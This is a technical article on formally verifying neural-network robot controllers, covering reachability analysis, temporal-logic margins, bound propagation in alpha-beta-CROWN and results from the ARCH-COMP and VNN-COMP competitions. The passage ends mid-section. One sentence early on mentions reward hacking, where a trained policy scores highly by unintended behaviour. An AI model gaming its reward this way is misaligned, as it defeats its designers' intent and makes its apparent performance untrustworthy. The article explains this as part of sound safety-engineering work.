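# Verifying learned robot controllers: proofs, robustness to changed conditions, and interpretability

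## Learned controllers and the parts of a guarantee

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that engineers train instead of writing line by line. It controls how a robot, vehicle or aircraft moves from moment to moment. Verifying one means showing that the machine will do what its makers require, and avoid what they forbid, under conditions stated beforehand. This work combines control theory, which uses equations to describe how machines move, with formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

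### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical system that a controller drives the plant, and they use the same word for the equations that stand for that system. The plant has a state: the list of numbers that, together with the controller's actions, settles what happens next. For a simple wheeled robot the list might hold its position, heading and speed. At regular intervals the controller takes in the state, or sensor readings that reveal part of it, and puts out an action such as a turning rate or a motor torque. The action changes the state, and the changed state is the controller's next input. Controller and plant joined in this way form the closed loop. In symbols,

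ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t_k)) from t_k until t_(k+1),

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, f the plant, u the action and π the controller, which machine-learning papers call a policy. The second half describes "sample and hold": the controller looks at the plant at time t_k and holds its action until it looks again. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe loops of this kind in their account of a yearly friendly competition, in which four verification tools attempted the same twelve control problems.

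The feedback loop makes a controller harder to judge than an image classifier, whose mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. A controller that steers slightly wrong puts the robot in a situation its training covered less well, where its next action is likely to be worse.

### How engineers train a controller

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function that scores what the robot does, and an algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error, mostly in simulation, until the total score is high. But the robot can score highly by behaving in ways that nobody wanted. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists this "reward hacking" among the reasons a reward function alone gives no assurance of safe behaviour.

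In imitation learning, the network learns from demonstrations instead of a reward, and is trained to output what an expert did in each recorded state. Small errors can then grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that sees an expert's runs of H steps each but cannot question the expert or try out actions itself. They construct families of problems in which the plant damps out every small push exponentially fast, with or without the expert at the controls. Even so, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed its training error by a factor exponential in H. The construction uses a pair of plants that the learner cannot tell apart from the recordings, and copying the expert of one plant destabilises the other. In a simulation of such a plant, applying no control eventually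 performed better than every learned policy they tried.

These are worst cases and do not predict that a given imitator will fail. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid such failures, including outputting several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that spread widely over the state space. But the result does show that low error on the recordings does not guarantee good behaviour in closed loop.

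The largest learned controllers are vision-language-action policies, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers take a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works and found that most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The networks in the ARCH-COMP problems are much smaller, with no more than a thousand neurons. One well-known vision-language-action model, π₀, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data that people produced by remote control. Such a network runs only a few times a second, so it usually outputs a chunk of future actions for the robot to carry out. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some of these policies score almost perfectly on a benchmark but fail after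 small changes to the scene.

### Why code review and testing fall short

A reviewer can check ordinary code by reading its rules. If a line applies the brakes when the gap falls below ten metres, the reviewer can ask whether ten metres is enough. A neural network has no such line. One of the small ARCH-COMP controllers takes four numbers as input, passes them through two layers of 64 neurons and outputs two numbers. This requires roughly 4,600 learned numbers, and although a reviewer can inspect them all, no single one means anything by itself.

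For a related reason, testing gives much weaker assurance for a network than for written code. A tester of written code can see each branch and choose a test case for each side of it. A network with 128 neurons of the common ReLU type, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, could in theory have up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of neurons switched on and off. Most never occur, but nobody can list the ones that do by reading the network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes that the input space is effectively infinite, so checking every input is not feasible, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on other inputs. Tests remain useful for finding faults, but they cannot on their own show that a network will never fail.

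### Five parts, and what happens when one changes

Every guarantee about a closed loop has the same form: for every starting state in a set X₀, and every disturbance within a bound W, the motion that the model f predicts satisfies the property φ from time 0 to time T. People choose all five of these items, and the ARCH-COMP results show how much a guarantee depends on each choice.

Take the collision-avoidance problem. A set of networks advises a pilot once a second to climb or descend. Another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, the pilot's own aircraft is already descending towards it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically over the next ten seconds. Each piece of advice leaves the pilot some freedom in how hard to accelerate. Some tools cannot follow all the pilot's options at once, so the organisers let them assume either that the pilot always takes the middle option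 or that the pilot always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property under both assumptions. At 22.5 feet per second they proved it for the middle pilot and refuted it for the bad one. At 25.5 it failed for both. So three feet per second in the starting state can turn a proof into a refutation, and so can a different assumption about the disturbance, which here is the pilot. (Even the proof for the bad pilot covers only that one habit. The original specification asks for every possible sequence of choices.)

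The model includes how the controller and plant connect. In the single-pendulum problem, the controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and three tools proved that the angle stays between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second. The fourth tool, immrax, handles only controllers that react continuously. With the same network and pendulum but continuous feedback, it found a run that reaches the safe range too late.

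The pendulum example also shows why the time window matters. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, and the specification applies only from 0.5 to 1 second. If it applied from 0 seconds, it would be false for nearly every starting state.

The property in the spacecraft-docking problem is a speed limit of 0.2 plus a term that grows with the distance to the other craft. All the permitted starting states meet this limit. Under a fixed limit of 0.3, some of them would violate the property before the controller acts, because the starting speed can reach 0.28 in each of two directions, or almost 0.4 overall.

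### One specification in full

The navigation problem in the same competition is small enough to write out completely.

| Part | Navigation robot |
|---|---|
| Starting states | x and y each anywhere in [2.9, 3.1]; heading θ = 0; speed ν = 0 |
| Disturbances | None |
| Model | ẋ = ν cos θ, ẏ = ν sin θ, θ̇ = u₁, ν̇ = u₂; both actions lie in [−1, 1], and the controller renews them every 0.2 s |
| Time | 0 to 6 s, which is thirty decisions |
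| Property | (x, y) is never in the square [1, 2] × [1, 2], and at 6 s it is in the square [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5] |

The obstacle lies on the straight line from start to goal, and the robot begins at rest, facing away from the goal. It must turn or reverse, pick up speed, go round the obstacle and be inside the goal at the sixth second. The property needs both an obstacle clause and a goal clause, because a robot that drives straight through the obstacle would satisfy the goal clause alone, and one that never moves would satisfy the obstacle clause alone.

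The table also shows what is left out. The robot is modeled as a point, so a user with a real robot would have to enlarge the obstacle by the size of the robot's body. Its position is known exactly, and its motors carry out commands perfectly. At 6.1 seconds, it may leave the goal or hit the obstacle without violating the specification. Sasaki and colleagues report results for two controllers, one trained on single states and one trained on whole sets of states at a time. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the specification for both, with very different computing times.

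### Signal temporal logic and its margin

Written English is too loose for a tool to check. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced, is a notation for requirements on quantities that vary over time. Its simplest ingredient is a comparison, for instance "the distance d to the obstacle is at least 1 metre". Operators then say when the comparison has to hold. With G for "always" and a time window as its subscript, the requirement "always at least 1 metre from the obstacle during the first second" becomes

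G_[0,1] (d(t) − 1 ≥ 0).

A second operator, F, means "at some time in the window", and the usual "and", "or" and "not" join the pieces. The navigation property is then

G_[0,6] ¬(1 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ 1 ≤ y ≤ 2) ∧ F_[6,6] (−0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 ∧ −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5).

Nested operators can also express recurring duties. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of visiting a kitchen every hour.

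A formula of this kind gives both a yes or no and a number, the margin, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the requirement. (The literature calls this number "robustness", a word that also has other meanings.) Tumova and colleagues set out the rules for computing it. The margin of a comparison is the amount by which it holds. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two margins. "Always" takes the minimum over the window, and "at some time" takes the maximum.

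Suppose a robot's distances, measured every 0.2 seconds, are 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 metres. Subtracting 1 metre from each leaves a minimum of 0.2, so the run satisfies the formula with a margin of 20 centimetres. A second run measures 1.5, 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 metres. Its margin is −0.1 metres, so it violates the formula even though its average distance is 1.2 metres. The margin depends on the smallest distance, not the average, because a collision can happen in a single moment.

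That calculation ignores the robot's movement between measurements. If the robot's speed never exceeds 1 metre per second and the obstacle stands still, the distance in the first run can fall to 1.15 metres at worst between two readings, so the true margin is at least 0.15 metres. Without a speed limit, the six measurements would not show how close the robot came to the obstacle between readings.

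*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a real machine's path never strays from the model's path by more than Δ, the real margin is at most Δ lower than the model's. If the model's margin is 0.2 metres, the real run therefore still satisfies the formula with a modelling error of up to 0.15 metres, provided that someone can establish that bound on the error.

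### Proved, refuted, unknown

A margin applies to a single run, but a specification covers the infinitely many runs from the starting set. A verification tool therefore works with sets. The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter. Because this set can seldom be computed exactly, the tool computes a somewhat larger set that contains it. If the larger set satisfies the property, the verdict is "proved". If a genuine run breaks the property, the verdict is "refuted". Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown".

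The third verdict, "unknown", is common and easy to misread. Suppose a robot's true top speed over all runs is 0.8, and a tool's enlarged set puts it at 1.1. The tool can prove that the speed stays below 1.2, but it can't establish whether the speed stays below 1, although it does. A real example is ARCH-COMP's quadrotor problem, in which a small four-rotor aircraft must settle at a given height. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full set of starting states but proved the property for a set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for the full set. The controller was the same in every case, so the "unknown" result reflected JuliaReach's precision.

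A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. Tools that use enlarged sets remain sound but are not complete, so they sometimes can't settle whether a property holds. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks, calls this a "don't know" state. Exact methods avoid that state but need more computation, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts their practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Soundness matters more for a safety case because an unsound tool can approve a dangerous machine, while an incomplete one wastes effort.

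Refutation also requires care, because an ordinary simulation rounds numbers and approximates the motion, so a simulated crash might in principle be an artefact. CORA and JuliaReach therefore compute a guaranteed envelope around the run before they report a violation.

A verifier can have bugs even if the method it implements is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tested for such bugs using networks with known, deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof had to be wrong. Some verifiers still reported proofs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the main contest for tools that analyse networks outside a control loop now includes this test. A careful assessor would confirm a proof with a second, independently written tool before relying on it.

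### All cases, or most cases with high confidence

Where no usable equations exist, or the network is too large, an engineer can instead run the system many times from random starts and count the failures. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, 299 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After 299 clean runs, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that a claim like this involves two probabilities: how often the system fails, and how sure the sample makes us of that figure. More runs improve both, but no number of runs proves that the system is safe from every start.

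The difference matters in practice when a controller fails only in a small corner of its starting set. One of the double-pendulum controllers in ARCH-COMP breaks its specification when all four starting values are at their maximum. If a controller failed only when all four were in the top tenth of their ranges, one random start in 10,000 would land there, and 299 runs would miss the failure about 97% of the time. The statistical claim that the failure rate is below 1% would still be true, but only for starts drawn the way the test drew them. A machine that often started in that corner could fail far more often.

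Learning theory offers a different statistical statement, a bound on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. These bounds are typically too loose to be useful for large networks, and according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European aviation regulator's guidance acknowledges this. That paper proposes checking a network at every point of a grid laid over its inputs and storing every deviation. This gives certainty at the grid points, but inputs between them need a separate argument unless the system rounds its inputs to the grid.

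### Two senses of robustness

Disturbance robustness means that a property holds for every disturbance within a stated bound. The ARCH-COMP unicycle, a simple model of a car, has an error in its acceleration of at most 0.0001 in either direction, and a proof must cover every error in that range. But the JuliaReach team modelled the error as a constant of unknown size, so their proof doesn't cover an error that changes direction halfway through.

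Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use, such as new lighting, a worn tyre, or a mug in place of a cup. It also includes the scene changes that make vision-language-action policies fail and the move from simulator to reality. Cleaveland and colleagues note that controllers verified as safe in simulation have still performed poorly on real hardware. Usually no one has specified a bound for the shift, and often no one could. Robustness to disturbances and robustness to distribution shift get confused because "robust" is the natural word for both, but a proof of the first does not cover a shift that takes the system outside the bound or makes the model wrong.

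An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, a term best known from automated driving. For a warehouse robot, it might specify dry floors, indoor lighting, loads up to 10 kilograms and people moving at walking pace. Some of these conditions become parts of a guarantee. The load limit becomes a range of masses in the model, and the walking pace becomes a bound on how fast an obstacle can approach. Others, such as lighting, are not part of the equations, so evidence for them has to come from measurement. The domain may also permit conditions that the training data never contained, so a shift from the training conditions can happen well inside it.

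### A readable controller and an explained one

A controller is interpretable if a competent person can read its own decision rule and use it to predict its actions. One such rule is "If the obstacle is less than 1.5 metres ahead, turn left at full rate; otherwise steer for the goal." The rule may be bad, but a reader can find that out, for instance by asking what happens when there is a wall on the left. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque controller's decision, produced by a separate method. It might be a coloured overlay on a camera image, marking the pixels that seemed to matter. The controller does not use the overlay, and the overlay may be wrong about how the controller decided.

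Some large policies fall between the two. Kadam and Parsa describe hierarchical designs in which one network writes a subtask in plain language and a second network carries it out. The text therefore affects what the robot does. But a person who reads "pick up the cup" still cannot predict the path of the arm, because the second network is still opaque.

Some post-hoc explanations can also be verified. In *FAME*, a set of inputs explains a decision if no permitted change to the remaining inputs can alter the decision. A verifier can then look for a counterexample, with the same three possible verdicts as for any other property.

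## Bounding what the network can output

Proving where a robot will go requires knowing which actions its controller can output. This question concerns only the network, not the plant or how the system changes over time. Each input is assumed to lie within a stated range, and together the ranges form a box. A verifier computes upper and lower limits on the output that hold for every input in the box.

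*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on how α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of recent years, works. It expresses verification questions in one form, which is to show that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box B, where the function F combines the network and the requirement. For example, if a steering network f must always output less than 1.5, the user sets F(x) = 1.5 − f(x), and any positive lower bound on F over B proves that the requirement holds there.

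### Intervals, and what they lose

The cheapest way to bound a network is to push ranges through it from front to back. A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x anywhere in [−1, 1].

This function is the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives [0, 2], because each ReLU receives a number between −1 and 1 and outputs a number between 0 and 1. That range is too wide to prove that f stays below 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if both neurons output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval propagation doesn't rule this out because it treats the neurons as independent, even though they receive the same x. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

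### Enclosing each ReLU between two lines

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on x. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the verifier finds one straight line that never rises above the ReLU on that range and another that never falls below it. Three cases cover everything:

| Range of the input z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Never positive (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Never negative (l ≥ 0) | z | z |
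| Both signs (l < 0 < u) | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

When the sign of the input is known, the ReLU is a straight line and the enclosure is exact. Otherwise, the upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph over the input's range, and the lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope α.

In the example, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. The x terms cancel when the lines are added, leaving 1. Linear relaxation therefore gives the bound f ≤ 1, which matches the exact maximum and proves the requirement f < 1.5.

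The lower lines α₁x and −α₂x add up to (α₁ − α₂)x. If α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the bound is x, which falls to −1 at the left end of the box. If α₁ = α₂, the bound is 0, the true minimum. Intervals, the crudest method, had already given 0, so badly chosen slopes can produce a looser bound than intervals do.

### Working backward through the layers

Real networks have many layers, and α,β-CROWN treats them from the output back to the input. It starts from F written as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, which is exact. It then replaces each neuron by one of its two lines. For a lower bound on F, a neuron with a positive weight gets its lower line and a neuron with a negative weight gets its upper line, since a large value there makes the sum smaller. What remains is a weighted sum of that layer's inputs. These are in turn an exact linear function of the neurons one layer further back, so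 the tool multiplies through by the layer's weights and repeats the replacement. When it reaches the input, it has

F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b for every x in the box.

The right-hand side is lowest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the bottom of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the top. If that lowest value is above zero, the property is proved.

The tool needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines. It finds them by running the same backward procedure with each neuron as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as the gradient calculation used in training.

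The best slopes depend on the property being checked. For f, slope 1 on both neurons is as good as any. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, the lower bound uses the upper line for the subtracted neuron. This gives αx − (1 − x)/2, whose lowest value on the box is −1 − α. Slope 1 gives −2, while slope 0 gives the true minimum of −1. α,β-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes for each property, using gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can leave the bound looser but still sound.

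Lines of this kind also exist for other operations, including sines, products and the smooth units that many controllers use. Li and colleagues can therefore include a plant's equations in F alongside the network, so the same verifier can check the Lyapunov and barrier conditions discussed later.

### Splitting the problem

When the lower bound on F is below zero, either the property is false or the lines were too loose. Branch-and-bound tightens the lines by splitting the box in two and bounding F on each half. On a smaller box, more neurons have inputs of known sign, and the lines for the rest fit more closely. The tool sets aside each piece where it has proved the property and splits the others again.

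In the worked example, splitting the input range once at x = 0 is enough for even interval arithmetic to find the exact range of f. On [0, 1], the input to ReLU(−x) is never positive, so that neuron outputs 0 and f lies in [0, 1]. The other half is the mirror image.

When there are several inputs, the tool must choose which one to cut. It can cut the widest, but Li and colleagues often prefer the input with the largest product of width and coefficient, |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ). An input of width 2 with coefficient 0.1 moves the bound by only 0.2, whereas one of width 0.5 with coefficient 3 moves it by 1.5, so the narrower input is better to cut.

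Cutting inputs works when there are few of them. Cutting five inputs into ten pieces each makes 100,000 boxes, and a graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands at a time. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each once would make 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers therefore split larger networks by neuron. They split on a neuron whose input can have either sign, assuming the input is positive in one branch and negative in the other, and bound F in each. (The β in α,β-CROWN stands for the multipliers that include these assumptions in the bound.) Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear, so this search always ends in principle. But each additional neuron split can double the number of branches.

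### The order of work

α,β-CROWN starts by trying to refute the property. It picks a large batch of points in the box, moves each one downhill on F and pushes it back whenever it leaves the box. A single point that breaks the requirement ends the job, and a tool that began with proof attempts would waste its time on every false property. If the search finds nothing, the tool runs one round of bound propagation without any splitting. Only if that is inconclusive does it start branch-and-bound, and it continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller boxes as it goes. When the time limit arrives before an answer, the verdict is "unknown".

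### Other ways to pose the problem

Linear bounds are a fairly recent choice. Li and colleagues compare them with older formulations, which hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver.

| Method | What it can handle | How it scales |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solvers such as dReal and Z3 | Nonlinear constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Poorly, with little use of GPUs |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks | Relatively shallow networks; each neuron of unknown sign adds a yes-or-no variable |
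| Semidefinite and sum-of-squares programming | Problems that fit a convex form; for sum-of-squares, polynomials | Poorly, because the matrices grow quickly with the problem |
| Linear bounds with branch-and-bound | Any operation that has known upper and lower lines | Tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU |

The comparison comes from a team that develops the method in the last row. Independent results mostly support it, as the contest figures below show, but the strongest tools also use methods from the other rows. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, uses a technique from satisfiability solvers. When it finds that a combination of neuron signs is impossible, it records the conflict and doesn't explore that combination again.

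*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes the verification problem as NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. SAT ReLU, a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built from logical formulas, shows why. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and the network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on every such formula. Useful verifiers exist because trained networks are often easier to verify than these constructed ones.

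### ACAS Xu: the founding case

Early work in the field centered on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built a version of it from 45 small networks, each with five inputs that describe the two aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one possible piece of advice, such as a turn or "clear of conflict", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks together with Reluplex, a satisfiability solver adapted to ReLUs.

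One property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. At every point of a five-dimensional box, at least one of the other four scores must therefore be lower. Splitting the box helps a great deal because the verifier can use a different score for each piece. For example, a strong left turn may score lower than "clear of conflict" in one piece, and a weak right turn may do so in another.

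Early tools took from seconds to days to answer these questions, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each of the 186 combinations of network and property a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits the problem, completed 54 of the 139 proofs, and the other 85 needed more than a single round of bounds.

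All ten properties concern the network's advice at one instant. Proving that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a dangerous position doesn't prove that two aircraft following its advice will avoid a collision. Closed-loop collision-avoidance problems address this by including the aircraft's motion over time.

### What the tools can solve

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on common hardware every year since 2020. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or refutation, gets none for no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for form the regular track, and the rest form an extended track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* covers 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams submitted tools, and one withdrew during the evaluation. α,β-CROWN won ahead of NeuralSAT and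 PyRAT. It had also won every year since 2021.

In July 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools for 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%, and Vibecheck followed with 3,108. PyRAT, in third place, solved 2,679. The winner's results on five benchmarks show where the limits lie:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
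|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generated camera images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image-generating networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers vary at their input, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions. It left a larger share unsettled on much smaller classifiers in which every pixel could change. Results also depend on the time limit and on how the problems were selected. The CORA problems allowed about 30 seconds each, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every case that a simple bound could prove.

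A solved problem doesn't necessarily mean a safe network, because the tool also solves a problem when it finds a counterexample. On the CORA classifiers, 127 of the 152 answers were counterexamples.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen built another benchmark by looking for problems that make a verifier time out. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their designers had trained to be easy to prove robust, with 10,000 test images for each classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. The network with the most timeouts classified 85.4% of its images correctly. The verifier proved 60.3% safe against changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in every colour value, and reached no verdict on 14.3%. In the contest, the winner solved 38 of 60 problems, which Kaulen had chosen to include many of these hard cases.

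Counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs. Across the regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The gap in proofs is partly because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and partly because the designers of some benchmarks had filtered out the easy cases.

The properties being checked are often modest. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The largest network in the contest, the photograph classifier VGG-16 from a separate benchmark, has 138 million parameters. The vision-language-action policies that now control some robots are 20 to 50 times larger. But for a controller with a handful of inputs and a few thousand neurons, an engineer can expect an answer to most questions of this kind in minutes.

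### How a proof can be wrong

Linear bounds provably never exclude a value the function can reach, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that add up the same neuron's weighted inputs in different orders can therefore get different results. If a verifier finds that F is at least 0.00000001, that margin may come entirely from rounding errors. Many fast GPU computations don't account for rounding, though PyRAT's developers say their tool does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

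Rounding also complicated the contest's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the limits, and both could count as right under the rules. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the limits exactly, and they recomputed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. A counterexample whose output is off by no more than 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that no such rule can settle the closest cases, because the standard program also rounds.

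Ordinary bugs have caused more visible problems. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe one in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. It affected Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, which used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, to search for counterexamples in networks with transformer layers. Gurobi could report "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems where counterexamples were expected. The competing α,β-CROWN team noticed the fault.

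In 2026 eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The count includes both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's 955 errors came largely from a late bug that garbled its counterexamples, which does not undermine a safety case. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. SobolBox can undermine a safety case, because it samples the network and reports a proof when the sampled outputs look safe. Its developer describes these proofs as unsound.

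A tool with no recorded errors may still have produced false proofs. For most problems nobody knows the true answer beforehand, so the organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns 10 points. Benchmarks with answers known by construction, such as SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, can expose some false proofs without another tool's counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with no recorded errors. That result is impressive, but it doesn't establish that Vibecheck's code is sound.

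Finally, a proof may be correct but apply to a different network from the one installed on the robot. Engineers often round a network's weights to fewer digits before installing it, or move it to a chip that adds numbers in a different order. Researchers also simplify networks to make them verifiable. The contest's version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, has a much smaller network at its core than the original, and the contest's vision transformers have two or three layers and a different normalisation step. Proofs about these versions don't apply to the full models. A proof can allow for small numerical differences. If someone can show that the installed network's F never differs from the verified network's by more than δ, then proving F > δ for the verified network guarantees F > 0 for the installed one.

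### Second tools and proof certificates

Running a second verifier protects against bugs only to the extent that the two tools are independent. SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so their agreement is no evidence against an error in that library. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck all make some use of Gurobi, the optimiser responsible for Marabou's false results. PyRAT is a better check on α,β-CROWN than SuperSimple because it doesn't need Gurobi and represents sets differently.

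A second verifier can also solve problems that the first cannot. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers of 2022 complemented one another. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. Adding a second verifier probably helped less by 2026, because α,β-CROWN scored close to the maximum on nearly every regular benchmark.

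Proof certificates would remove much of the need to trust either tool. Anyone can already check a refutation by running the network on the reported input. A proof could come with a record of its steps, which a short, separate program then checks. For the proof that the two-neuron example never goes below zero, the record needs only the slopes α₁ = α₂ = ½. The checker confirms, using exact fractions to avoid rounding, that x/2 and −x/2 lie under their ReLUs and add up to zero. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the slopes or whether its code has bugs. For a real network, the record would also list every piece from branch-and-bound, with slopes for each, so it can grow very large. The checker would have to confirm that the pieces cover the whole box. Several groups have built verifiers that produce such records, but VNN-COMP still accepts "proved" without one, and Ladner and colleagues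 list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

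## Checking the closed loop over a fixed time

Reachability analysis uses bounds on a network's output to bound the robot's state. A tool carries the output bounds through the plant's equations, one control period at a time, up to the time limit. For every moment in that time, it produces a region that contains every state the closed loop could be in.

### One control period at a time

For the navigation robot, which must go round an obstacle and be in its goal at six seconds, the calculation runs as follows.

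1. Enclose the starting states.
2. Bound the network's action for every state in that set.
3. Push the set through the plant's equations for 0.2 seconds, covering every possible action and every moment in between.
4. Check whether the resulting region touches the obstacle.
5. Take the region at 0.2 seconds as the new starting set and go back to step 2.

After thirty rounds, the tool checks that the final region lies entirely inside the goal.

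The tool can bound the first round almost without analyzing the network. The robot starts at rest and both actions lie between −1 and 1, so after 0.2 seconds its speed is at most 0.2 and it has moved at most 0.02. But if the tool uses the same action range for all thirty rounds, the robot could be up to 18 units away, which is too loose a bound to prove anything. The tool therefore has to compute a narrower range of actions for each round's set.

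The argument for soundness is by induction, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) write it out in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. If the region at one step contains every state the system could be in, and the tool encloses every state that can follow from that region, then the next region also contains every state the system could be in. If any step leaves out a possible state, the guarantee fails for all later steps.

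### Why the errors grow

*Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) points out that loose bounds compound over time in a feedback loop, because the network's output affects its next input. A loose bound on an image classifier reduces precision only once.

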